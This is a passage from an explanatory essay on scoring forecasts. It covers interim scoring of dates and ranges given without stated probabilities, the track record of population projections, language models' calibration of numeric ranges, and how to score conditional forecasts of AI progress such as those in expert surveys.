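The pinball loss can score forecast dates even when the event hasn't happened yet. Brehmer and Gneiting's general form allows any function that never decreases, including one that rises with the date until the day of scoring and is constant afterwards. In practice, the organiser replaces every date later than the day of scoring with that day, in both the forecasts and the outcome. A forecaster can't gain by misreporting, but for now they also lose nothing by reporting 2060 instead of 2050.

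Suppose it is 2032 and no government has yet restricted a release. The interim score replaces any later date with 2032, including the unknown date of the event, so the median expert's dates of 2028, 2030 and 2034 become 2028, 2030 and 2032. The losses are 0.25 × 4 = 1, 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0, for a total of 2. A rival who gave 2029, 2033 and 2045 has a loss of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and is ahead. If the restriction then comes later in 2032, the organisers can use the full dates, and the totals become 2.5 for the median expert and 4.5 for the rival. Until an event happens, interim scores penalise only dates that were too early, so an interim ranking favours whoever gave the latest dates.

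The same replacement works for events that may never happen. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance that no government will ever restrict a release cannot give a date for the 75% quantile. They can answer "after 2100", and if the rules end scoring in 2100, that answer counts as 2100.

All of the median expert's dates for artificial general intelligence are still in the future, so the interim loss is zero and will stay zero until 2039 unless the panel decides sooner that such a system exists. The dates are also conditional on such a system existing before 2100. An organiser who wants evidence earlier can ask for the probability that one will exist by each of several nearer dates, and score each answer when its date arrives.

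## Scoring ranges that carry no stated probability

Many published ranges lack the stated probability needed to calculate an interval score. For decades the United Nations published low and high variants of its population projections without saying how likely the actual population was to fall between them. Some stock analysts publish bull, base and bear values for a share without probabilities, and low and high cases for AI investment or job losses often lack them too. Anyone who scores such a range has to choose a probability for it, and that choice can determine which forecaster scores best.

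Suppose two forecasters estimate how many AI incidents will kill someone in 2027. One gives range A, 10 to 20, the other gives range B, 5 to 40, and the count turns out to be 25. Range B contains the outcome, so its interval score is its width, 35, whatever coverage the scorer assumes. Range A is 10 wide but misses by 5, and the penalty for that miss grows with the assumed coverage.

| Coverage the scorer assumes | Range A | Range B |
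|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 | 35 |
| 60% | 10 + 5 × 5 = 35 | 35 |
| 80% | 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 | 35 |
| 90% | 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 | 35 |

A scorer who reads both as 50% ranges declares A the winner, and one who reads them as 80% ranges declares B the winner, though neither has made an arithmetic error.

Perhaps A's author meant a 50% range and B's author an 80% range. Scoring each at its own level gives 30 and 35, but those scores aren't comparable, because the same beliefs lead to a worse expected score at 80% than at 50%. Someone whose beliefs form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 should expect an interval score of about 25 for an honest 50% range and about 35 for an honest 80% range.

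### Why a better formula would not help

No score can judge every range fairly without information about how the forecaster chose it. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this is impossible even when the forecaster states the coverage. If forecasters are asked only for some range that has at least a 50% chance of containing the outcome and is no wider than it needs to be, no scoring rule makes the correct answers score best, so such a range is not elicitable.

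A small example shows why. Suppose a forecaster has two accounts of how next year might go and gives each an even chance.

| Number of incidents | First account | Second account | Forecaster's overall belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 10–20 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 20–30 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| 30–40 | 30% | 20% | 25% |

The range 0–20 has a 50% chance under both accounts, so it is a correct answer under either. The range 10–30 has a 60% chance under the first account, which makes it wider than necessary, and a 40% chance under the second, which is too little. A working score would therefore give 10–30 a worse expected loss than 0–20 under each account. The forecaster's own expected loss is the average of the two, so 10–30 would also do worse overall. But its overall chance is exactly 50%, so the score would penalize an answer that is just as correct as 0–20.

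Asking for the *shortest* range with 50% coverage removes the choice between 0–20 and 10–30, but a score can then favour the wrong range. Suppose one account spreads half the probability evenly over 0–10 and the other half evenly over 20–50, so its shortest 50% range is 0–10. A second account spreads the first half over 0–20 instead, so its shortest range is 0–20. A forecaster who is 99% sure of the first account gives 0–10 a 49.75% chance, and has to extend the range to 20 to reach 50% because so little probability lies between 10 and 20. One percent of doubt therefore doubles the width of the correct answer but only slightly changes any score's expected value. If a score clearly favours 0–10 under the first account, it will still favour 0–10 when a small enough doubt has already made 0–20 the correct answer.

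This proof uses beliefs with a gap in them, and Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether some score works for smoother ones, such as mixtures of bell curves. When a belief has a single symmetric peak, the interval score rewards the shortest range, because that range is also the central one.

A scorer can elicit the most likely range of a fixed width. If all forecasters must name the range of width ten that is most likely to contain the outcome, a loss of 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss makes honesty optimal, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that this is essentially the only score that does. It could apply to range A, which has a width of ten, but not to range B. It also discards what the low and high cases are supposed to show about uncertainty, since a forecaster who is nearly certain and one who is guessing both give a range of the same width.

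Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, consider a researcher who has two long series of ranges and knows their target coverage, say 90%, but not how the forecasters split the remaining 10% between the two sides. If both series contain 90% of the outcomes, the usual advice is to prefer the shorter ranges. If one of them doesn't, the researcher has to trade width against coverage, and Askanazi and colleagues call the general problem difficult and "perhaps unsolvable".

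The obvious way to score a range, penalizing width and rewarding hits, can favor false precision. Suppose the loss is 0.01 for each unit of width, minus 1 for a hit. A forecaster whose beliefs form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 has a central 50% range about 67 wide, so the expected loss is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17. A single number has no width and almost never hits, so its expected loss is lower, at 0. The more uncertain the forecaster, the stronger the reason to claim perfect precision. Statisticians call this Casella's paradox. Lowering the width penalty avoids it only if the scorer already knows how uncertain the quantity is.

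The interval score avoids the paradox, but a range can still score better while being both wider and less likely to contain the outcome. In one example, outcomes lie between 0 and 100, and small values are the most likely. The shortest 75% range is 13 wide and has an expected interval score of 29. A range 19 wide with only a 70% chance of containing the outcome has a better (lower) expected score of 26, because its ends are closer to the quantiles that the interval score is based on.

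Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters should replace ranges with full distributions, which the logarithmic score can compare. Most people making three-scenario forecasts won't supply full distributions, and the argument doesn't require them. Askanazi and colleagues grant that quantile-based scores work well when everybody knows which quantiles the ends of a range represent, so a survey that names its quantiles avoids the problem. Published low and high cases are harder to score than the ranges in their paper because they don't state even a target coverage.

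### Plausible but not probable

Many people who write scenarios would say that scoring them is a mistake. Scenario planners write a few stories about the future so that an organisation can prepare for each. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual criteria: each story should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the organisation's decisions and challenging to its expectations, and the stories should differ in structure. A plausible story can happen but need not be likely, and planners treat all the stories in a set as equally plausible. Their best-known success was at the oil company Shell, whose planners included restricted oil supply among their scenarios in the early 1970s. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's managers had already worked through a disruption of that kind, so it hardly mattered how likely they had thought it was.

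*The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives further reasons to leave probabilities out. An electricity price will almost certainly not follow any scenario's path exactly, so a probability for one path means little. Publishing scenarios can also change how likely they are. For example, the likelihood of each scenario from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, depends partly on how the scenarios influence the governments that set up the panel. A scenario of rapid AI progress could likewise lead to laws that slow that progress.

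The first reason is sound for a single path but doesn't extend to a range. The chance that a price ends up *between* two figures is an ordinary probability. Claims about ranges also slip back in easily. Britain's National Grid said that it applied no probabilities to its energy scenarios, and in the next sentence that together they "define an envelope within which the true future lies". Taken literally, that is a 100% range, and one outcome outside it would prove it wrong. (The interval score can't grade such a claim, because the penalty for a miss would be infinite.)

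Publishers of low, medium and high figures often distinguish projections from forecasts. A projection shows what would follow from a set of assumptions, so only an error in the calculation can make it wrong. In its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration describes its outlooks as showing what could happen under specific assumptions. An internal policy at Canada's statistical office requires several sets of figures for any future date and forbids staff to label one of them "most probable".

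Readers use projections as forecasts anyway. Dion and Galbraith (2015), who work at that office, report in *Back to the future* that users almost always turn to the middle variant and treat it as a prediction. They cite the demographer Nathan Keyfitz's argument that if demographers can't judge which ranges of fertility or mortality are most likely, nobody can. They also admit that demographers ask themselves what is likely when they choose their assumptions. According to Thomas, Syse and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Accuracy of National Population Projections*, Norway's statisticians consider the medium assumptions the most plausible, even though the projections are formally conditional calculations.

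Experiments also suggest that scenarios affect people's forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes a 2013 study in which people forecast demand for mobile phones after reading an optimistic story, a pessimistic one, both or neither. They responded differently to the two kinds of story. Across such studies, scenarios made forecasts more accurate only in some circumstances.

The planners' position is reasonable for stories but weak for numbers. Someone who publishes a low case of 10 and a high case of 20 expects readers to find that range more informative than 1 to 1,000, and that is a claim about likelihood. Scenario builders also check their own scenarios against events. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested their software by generating possible conflicts among six countries as of January 2021 and comparing them with the next five years. The scenarios put five of the fifteen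 pairs of countries at war, and those five included all three wars that broke out. In effect, this test checked coverage and width, though the designers already knew what had happened.

#### Degrees of possibility

Possibility theory expresses plausibility in numbers without calling it probability. Each outcome gets a degree from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (entirely plausible), and the degrees don't have to add up to 1. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, explains the appeal with two 50:50 forecasts, one for a coin after a hundred test flips and the other for a match between obscure teams that have never met. The probabilities are the same, but the second forecast rests on ignorance. With degrees of possibility, a pundit can give both teams 0.5 and leave the rest of the scale unused to show how little anyone knows.

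Lawson proposes five numbers for judging such forecasts, using US severe-storm outlooks as the example. Suppose a forecaster gives slow AI progress a possibility of 0.2, moderate 0.8 and rapid 0.4. The *ignorance* is what the highest degree leaves unused, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing each degree by 0.8 gives 0.25, 1 and 0.5, and the other four numbers come from these:

| | Rapid happens | Moderate happens |
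|---|---|---|
| Depth of truth (rescaled degree of what happened) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diffuseness (average of the rescaled degrees) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Support margin (depth minus diffuseness) | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Conditional necessity (1 minus the highest rescaled degree among the other outcomes) | 0 | 0.50 |

The scorecard diagnoses individual forecasts but does not rank them. A forecaster who calls every scenario entirely possible gets a perfect depth of truth whatever happens, but a diffuseness of 1 and zeros for support margin and conditional necessity show that the forecast was uninformative. The five numbers also don't settle which of two forecasters did better when one has the greater depth and the other the lower diffuseness. Lawson also converts the degrees into probabilities, with ignorance as an extra outcome, so that conventional scores can apply, but comparing forecasters this way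 means using probabilities again.

### How often published ranges contained the outcome

Past low and high cases show how often outcomes tend to fall within such ranges, and population projections offer the longest record. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) explains that the UN made its low and high variants by assuming half a child fewer or more per woman than in the medium variant. The 2005 population fell between the low and high variants from ten years earlier in only about 20% of 212 countries. One likely reason is that half a child per woman changes only the number of young children in the first ten years, while errors in migration or death rates affect every age group. To contain 95% of the outcomes for countries of about a billion people, a range would have had to run from the medium figure divided by 1.11 to that figure times 1.11. For countries of about 100,000,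 the factor was 1.45.

Canada's record is shorter but more detailed. Statistics Canada's *Analysis of previous editions of the projections* and Dion and Galbraith together cover seven editions.

| Edition | Did the range contain the population? |
|---|---|
| 1972–2001 | Yes, in 2001 |
| 1976–2001 | Yes, barely, in 2001 |
| 1984–2006 | No, too low |
| 1989–2011 | No, too low |
| 1993–2016 | Yes, but only from 2004 |
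| 2000–2026 | No, high case of 34.0 million for 2011 against 34.5 million |
| 2005–2031 | No, high case of 34.2 million for 2011 against 34.5 million |

Three of the seven ranges (43%) contained the outcome. If these had been independent 80% ranges, the chance of three or fewer hits would have been about 3%, so treating them as 50% ranges fits better. But the editions weren't independent. In all four misses, the range was too low. An unexpected rise in immigration in the 1990s largely explains the first two, and more births and non-permanent residents than the statisticians expected contributed to the last two.

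The first edition also shows the risk of judging a central figure by its total alone. Its medium case for 2001 was 31.05 million people, and the actual population was 31.02 million. But the medium case assumed 2.2 children per woman, when the actual figure was 1.54, and 120,000 immigrants a year, less than half the actual number. The two errors cancelled out in the total but not in the age structure, so the actual population was much older than projected.

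The coverage of a low–high pair may change from year to year. In *Norges usikre demografiske framtid*, Keilman, Pham and Hetland used a statistical model to estimate the chance that fertility would stay within the official Norwegian assumptions published in 1999. It was 46% for 2010, 31% for 2030 and 24% for 2050, because uncertainty grew faster than the gap between the low and high cases. For life expectancy, the chance rose from just over a third in the first decade to just over 60% in 2050. These figures are advance estimates, not counts of hits, but they imply that a scorer who assigns one coverage level to a whole set of projections will probably misread some of them.

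In July 2014 the UN published its first official probabilistic population projections for all countries, two years after New Zealand made a similar change. The usual scoring rules apply when a forecast states a distribution, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Keilman, 2020) used them on forecasts for France, the Netherlands and Norway. *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (2026), which checks a forecast of Norway for 2003–2023, still found that errors in the official population data made the evaluation harder.

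The EIA's energy outlooks have high and low cases for economic growth and for oil and gas supply, among others. Each case changes a particular assumption, so the cases were not meant to give a range for every quantity. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) instead placed the distribution of past outlooks' errors around the current central projection. This described the uncertainty better than the spread of the EIA's scenarios. The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

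The shape of the distribution also matters. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examined the errors in past forecasts for more than 170 sectors of US energy production and use. Extreme errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. Triangular distributions, which analysts often draw through a low, a central and a high figure, did even worse because they give no probability to outcomes outside the range. Few AI forecasts have a long enough record for Kaack and colleagues' method, so for now AI forecasters have to state the uncertainty themselves.

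#### Language models and the missing level

AI systems also produce ranges without a stated probability. When asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million but no probability. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how much the stated probability matters. It used 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the number of deaths in an air crash, whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Eleven language models could search an archive of earlier news before answering.

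When the instructions asked for 90% ranges, no model reached 90% coverage. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. For two models, Qin and Andriushchenko also ran the test without mentioning a level:

| | Coverage, 90% requested | Coverage, no level | Interval score, 90% requested | Interval score, no level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.33% | 68.24% | 7.32 | 11.44 |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.60% | 66.99% | 7.00 | 10.71 |

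(The interval scores are on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better.) Without a stated probability level, the models gave narrower ranges that contained fewer outcomes. Qin and Andriushchenko describe these ranges as less well calibrated, which is true if they are read as 90% ranges, but the models hadn't been told to aim for 90%. GPT-5.4's ranges would have almost perfect coverage if read as 70% ranges. The experiment shows that the ranges models give without a stated level cover well under 90% of outcomes, and that anyone who wants a 90% range has to ask for one and then expect it to be too narrow.

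### What a scorer can do

The best remedy is to go back to the forecasters before anyone knows the outcome and ask for a range with a stated probability, such as the range between their 10% and 90% quantiles. A forecaster who first gave 10 to 20 might now give 6 to 32, and the interval score then applies as usual.

A simpler option is to ask the forecaster what probability they had in mind for the range already published, but the interval score rewards understating it. Lowering the stated coverage reduces the penalty for a miss without changing the width, so range A scores 60 if its author claims 80%, 30 for a claim of 50% and 21 for a claim of 10%. The scorer can avoid this by treating the claim as a yes-or-no forecast, "there is an 80% chance that the outcome falls between 10 and 20", and scoring it by squared error. Since the author can't move the ends of a published range, their best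 strategy is then to state the probability they believe. This score measures how well the author judged that range, but it can't rank two people with different ranges, because each has answered a different question.

If the forecasters won't reply, the scorer can choose a level, announce it before the outcome and invite objections. Publishing the rule "low and high cases without a stated probability count as 80% ranges" in 2026 gives forecasters time to correct it and stops the scorer from choosing a level later to favour a particular forecaster. If a publisher has a track record, the level should come from that. Canada's three hits in seven support 50% better than 80%, and the Norwegian estimates are a reason to set different levels for near and distant dates.

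Scorers often choose a probability level after the outcome is known, when any single choice looks suspicious. They can instead report the scores at several levels, along with the level at which the winner changes, which is 60% for ranges A and B. Often the same range wins at every level. Range A would have done so if there had been 15 fatal incidents, and range B if there had been 35. The winner depends on the level only when one range is narrower and the other comes closer to the outcome.

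As a last resort, a scorer can publish coverage and width without a score and let readers decide how much extra width a hit is worth. Askanazi and colleagues note that researchers commonly do this. For quantities in different units, the ratio of the high figure to the low one is a fairer measure of width than the difference. The ratio is 2 for range A and 8 for range B. Over twenty questions, a scorer might report that one forecaster's ranges contained 9 outcomes with a typical ratio of 2 and another's contained 16 with a typical ratio of 8. A planner who must keep a hospital supplied will probably prefer the second forecaster, and an investor choosing between two projects may prefer the first.

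## Scoring forecasts of what follows if a scenario comes true

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. By their own estimate, then, there is an 86% chance that nobody will ever be able to check their forecasts for a rapid-progress world against an outcome.

Such forecasts are still worth scoring, because much of the disagreement about AI is about what would follow from a scenario. Karger and colleagues estimated that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of how fast AI will advance. An organiser who scored only the scenario probabilities would learn little about the larger source of disagreement.

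### What the surveys asked

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy ("AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters gave rapid progress the lowest chance, 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table gives each group's median overall forecast of growth and employment, followed by its median forecast if progress is rapid.

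| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5%, 3.3% | 2.5%, 3.7% | 2.5%, 3.7% | 2.4%, 3.5% |
| Growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.5%, 3.5% | 3.0%, 5.3% | 2.5%, 4.0% | 2.8%, 4.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58.3%, 55.0% | 60.0%, 54.0% | 58.2%, 54.6% | 60.0%, 57.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel similar questions about harm in May and June 2026. If progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, and a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

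Two of the Institute's headline results don't depend on an AI scenario. They are the 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the dates for a government restriction on a model's release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, but the Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released them. The Institute would have to ask for the restriction dates again under each scenario to find out whether experts expect faster progress to bring earlier restrictions.

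### Score only the scenario that happens

The usual rule for a conditional forecast is to score it if its condition comes true and to give it a loss of zero otherwise. Let $F_s$ be the forecast for scenario $s$, $q_s$ the forecaster's own probability for that scenario, and $S$ any strictly proper score. The forecaster's expected loss on this forecast is

$$q_s\times \mathbb{E}\bigl[S(F_s,Y)\mid s\text{ occurs}\bigr].$$

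The choice of $F_s$ doesn't affect $q_s$, so the forecaster does best by making the second factor as small as possible. Since $S$ is strictly proper, they do that by reporting what they believe about $Y$ in a world where $s$ occurs. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) calls this result trivial, and it holds for any condition the forecaster gives a positive probability.

The rule can take a long time to produce a score. The median LEAP expert expected 2026 cybercrime losses of $25 billion if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI should publish its 2026 figure in 2027, but the organisers can't know which forecast to score until the panel chooses a scenario in December 2030.

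A loss of zero is also a perfect score, which matters when forecasters help choose the scenario. Someone who predicted 6% growth under rapid progress will know by December 2030 that growth was nowhere near that. If the panel chooses "moderate", their bad forecast gets a loss of zero.

#### Little reward for unlikely scenarios

The rule's weakness is the factor $q_s$, which gives forecasters little reason to be careful about scenarios they think unlikely. Suppose a forecaster expects average growth of 3.3% under rapid progress but carelessly writes 5.3%. Under squared error, the slip adds 4 to their expected loss if progress is rapid. If they give rapid progress a 14% chance, the slip raises their overall expected loss by 0.56. If they give it 1%, the increase is 0.04, and if they are sure it won't happen, they can write anything without raising their expected loss.

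The incentive to do research shrinks in the same way. If an hour of reading cut a forecast's squared error by one point, and each point were worth $20 in prizes, a forecaster with the economists' average probabilities could expect to gain $7.72 by spending the hour on the slow scenario and $2.80 by spending it on the rapid one. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 1% chance could expect to gain 20 cents from an hour spent on the rapid scenario.

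So forecasters will tend to be least careful about the futures they dismiss, and those futures sometimes come true. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that experts and superforecasters predicted that certain AI capabilities relevant to biological weapons would not emerge until at least 2030, although some already had.

An organiser can strengthen the incentive by multiplying the loss for unlikely scenarios by a fixed number. With the economists' average probabilities, multiplying the loss for rapid progress by 3.4 would give it the same expected weight as the loss for moderate progress. The rule stays proper because multiplying by a constant doesn't change which report is best. However, a single surprising outcome then has a large effect on the ranking.

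The multiplier must not depend on the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose the organiser divides each forecaster's loss for rapid progress by the probability they gave that scenario. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 14% chance, and expects a squared error of 4 if it happens, has an expected loss of 4 after the division if they report 14%, but only 2 if they report 28%. Taking the extra 14 points from the moderate scenario adds only 0.04 to their expected Brier score, so they gain by overstating the chance of rapid progress.

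#### Conditional forecasts are not estimates of AI's effect

The rule doesn't reward forecasters for estimating the effect of AI, although readers will take the gap between a forecaster's rapid and slow figures as that effect. Suppose the next few years bring either a boom with 3% growth or a slump with 1% growth, each with a 50% chance, and that AI makes no difference to growth. Companies buy more computing power in a boom, so rapid progress has a 25% chance in a boom and a 5% chance in a slump. If progress is rapid, the chance that there was a boom is therefore five in six. Average growth is 2.67% if progress is rapid and 1.88% if it isn't. An honest forecaster reports that gap of 0.8 percentage points, and the rule rewards them for it, even though the effect of AI is zero.

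*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a conditional score observationally proper if it rewards forecasts that are correct about the cases we observe, and counterfactually proper if it rewards forecasts that are correct about the cases we don't observe.

In Karger and colleagues' study, economists expect 59.2% of adults to be working or seeking work in 2050 after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. Among about 270 million adults, that is a difference of 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million and attribute to AI. But they warn in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate the effect of AI.

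Questions about regulation would be even harder to interpret, because a government that blocks new models might slow AI progress. Forecasters could for that reason give restrictions a high probability in the slow scenario, and a reader might wrongly conclude that slow progress causes governments to impose restrictions.

### Looking back only after something dramatic

Scoring a forecast only if its scenario occurs looks a lot like the common bad habit of ignoring forecasts until something dramatic happens and then checking who predicted it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this practice discredits good forecasters.

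An example with one quantity shows the difference between the two. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance. If it happens, they think cybercrime losses will be either $50 billion or $90 billion, with equal chances. If it doesn't, they think losses will be either $40 billion or $52 billion, with equal chances. Their average forecast is $70 billion with rapid progress, $46 billion without it, and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 46 = $50.8 billion overall. The table gives the expected squared error of two answers to the question "What will losses be?"

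| Answer | Scored whatever happens | Scored only if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| $50.8 billion | 201 | 769 |
| $70 billion | 570 | 400 |

The honest overall figure scores best by a wide margin if the organiser scores every outcome. But a forecaster who expects the organiser to score forecasts only after rapid progress will answer as if rapid progress were certain, because the best answer is then $70 billion.

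If the question is instead "What will losses be if AI progress is rapid?", the right-hand column still applies and $70 billion is still the best answer, but it is now also the honest one. Both procedures apply the same formula to the same outcomes, but only the second is proper, because forecasters are asked for the conditional forecast that the formula scores.

Selecting cases by the quantity being forecast is worse. If people look back only when losses have passed $80 billion, the best answer is $90 billion, an outcome this forecaster gives a 10% chance.

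Lerch and colleagues give the general result, which Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011. Suppose an organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, and the forecaster believes the distribution $g$. The best report is then not $g$ but

$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

If the weight is 1 for dramatic outcomes and 0 for all others, the weighted forecast is the forecaster's belief about how a dramatic event would turn out.

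Lerch and colleagues simulated two forecasters of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. One knew everything that was predictable about the quantity, and the other, an "extremist", knew the same but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the good forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. This reversal happens only when the quantity is hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made it more predictable, the good forecaster had the lower error on the extreme cases too.

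They found the same reversal in real forecasts of US growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. The best of four statistical models for growth lost its lead when they counted only the worst tenth or so of quarters. Judged on the extreme cases alone, all four models even seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

#### Caring about extremes without rewarding alarm

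The remedy is to score every case. An organiser who cares mostly about disasters can score a question about them every year, whether or not one happens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that losses will exceed $80 billion. A forecaster who says 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09, while an alarmist who says 90% has one of 0.73. In a year when losses do pass $80 billion, the alarmist's error is 0.01 and the error of the forecaster who said 10% is 0.81, so nobody should judge them on that year alone.

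The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score extends this to many thresholds, with more weight on the extreme ones. When Lerch and colleagues used it in their simulation, the good forecaster came first again and the extremist last. But they found that such scores are not much better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad. The scores can also mislead when no extreme event occurs in the sample, because the forecaster who gave the extreme the lowest probability then scores best. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecaster who gave it 0.08% will score better than one who gave it 1%, but that will be almost no evidence of which of them was right.

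Selecting cases by outcome also misleads people who only want to check for bias. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales as an example. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so a manager who looks only at those items will conclude that the forecasts were too high, even if they were perfect. Tichy advises grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For AI incidents, that means collecting all the events to which someone gave about 10% and checking whether about a tenth of them happened, rather than collecting the events that happened and asking why the forecasts were so low.

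### A check that needs no waiting

Organisers can test conditional forecasts before anything happens, by checking whether they fit the forecaster's other answers. If $p_1,p_2,p_3$ are the scenario probabilities and $m_1,m_2,m_3$ the average outcomes expected in each scenario, the overall average must be

$$m=p_1m_1+p_2m_2+p_3m_3.$$

A forecaster might give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and expect average growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in those scenarios. Their overall average then has to be 0.8 + 1.125 + 0.6 = 2.525%. If they said 3%, their forecasts are inconsistent, but the check doesn't show which number is wrong. Raising the chance of rapid progress to about 42%, or growth under rapid progress to about 7.2%, would make the 3% consistent.

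Inconsistent forecasts can score worse than consistent ones whatever happens. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance. They put the chance of a government restriction on AI at 80% if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't, and 60% overall. The first three figures imply an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, not 60%. A rival's forecasts, in the same order, are 27%, 86%, 33% and 47%, which are consistent. The table shows each forecaster's total squared error, counting zero for the conditional forecast whose condition fails.

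| Outcome | Inconsistent forecaster | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, restriction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Rapid progress, no restriction | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| No rapid progress, restriction | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| No rapid progress, no restriction | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The rival wins in every row, so the inconsistent forecaster could have improved their score without knowing anything more about AI.

The check gives only weak evidence about unlikely scenarios. In the growth example, rounding the overall average from 2.525% to 2.5% lowers the implied growth under rapid progress from 4% to 3.8%, while an overall average of 2.6% would raise it to 4.5%. A forecaster can also pass by making up consistent numbers.

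#### Why it fails for medians

The equation holds for averages but not for medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to slow progress, with growth of exactly 2%, and a 40% chance to rapid progress, with growth of exactly 5%. The weighted average of the two scenario medians is 3.2%, but the overall median is 2%, because growth is more likely than not to be 2%. The forecaster would therefore fail the check despite being consistent.

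Karger and colleagues asked for medians, so the equation need not hold for their respondents. They calculated the weighted average anyway, but queried an answer only if the average differed from the overall forecast by more than five times that forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% overall would have been queried only if their scenario forecasts had a weighted average above 15%, so the check would catch a misplaced decimal point but few smaller errors.

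Their stricter check, that the overall median lies between the lowest and highest scenario medians, does work. They let the experts and superforecasters revise their answers, then removed those that still failed. The main growth results include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, whom they had not asked to revise. Many people evidently find it hard to keep conditional and overall forecasts consistent.

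For a sharper test, an organiser can ask for the probability of falling below a fixed threshold in each scenario, because the average of these, weighted by the scenario probabilities, should equal the forecaster's overall probability. Suppose a forecaster's overall median for growth is 2.5% and their scenario probabilities are again 40%, 45% and 15%. If the chance of growth below 2.5% is 70% under slow progress, 45% under moderate and 10% under rapid, the weighted average is 28 + 20.25 + 1.5 = 49.75%, which is close enough to the 50% that a median requires.

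### When the world matches none of the scenarios

Everything so far assumes that one scenario occurred. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) starts from the more common case, in which the world ends up between scenarios. It studies computer models that project, for example, how many people will catch a disease if 30% or 50% of the population gets vaccinated, when the actual vaccination rate turns out to be 41%.

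The gap between a projection and what happened then has two sources. One is model miscalibration, the error the model would have made even if the scenario had come true exactly. The other is scenario deviation, the difference that arises because reality departed from the scenario. In symbols, if $P(x)$ is the model's projection for scenario $x$, $T(x)$ is what would truly have happened under it, and $x^*$ is what occurred,

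$$P(x)-T(x^*)=\bigl[P(x)-T(x)\bigr]+\bigl[T(x)-T(x^*)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model projects growth of 2.1% if 30% of firms adopt AI and 3.0% if 70% do. Adoption reaches 55% and growth is 2.2%, so the low projection misses by 0.1 points and the high one by 0.8. If growth would have been 1.7% at 30% adoption and 2.5% at 70%, the model's miscalibration was similar in both scenarios. It overstated growth by 0.4 points in the low one and 0.5 in the high one. The rest of each miss is scenario deviation, which arises because actual adoption differed from the scenario's. It added 0.3 points to the high projection's miss, but in the low scenario it was −0.5 points and hid the miscalibration.

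Nobody observes $T(30\%)$ or $T(70\%)$, so an evaluator has to estimate them or work around them. Howerton and Lessler compare three approaches.

| Approach | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible scenarios only | Scores only the scenarios that came close to what happened | Counts the remaining scenario deviation as model error |
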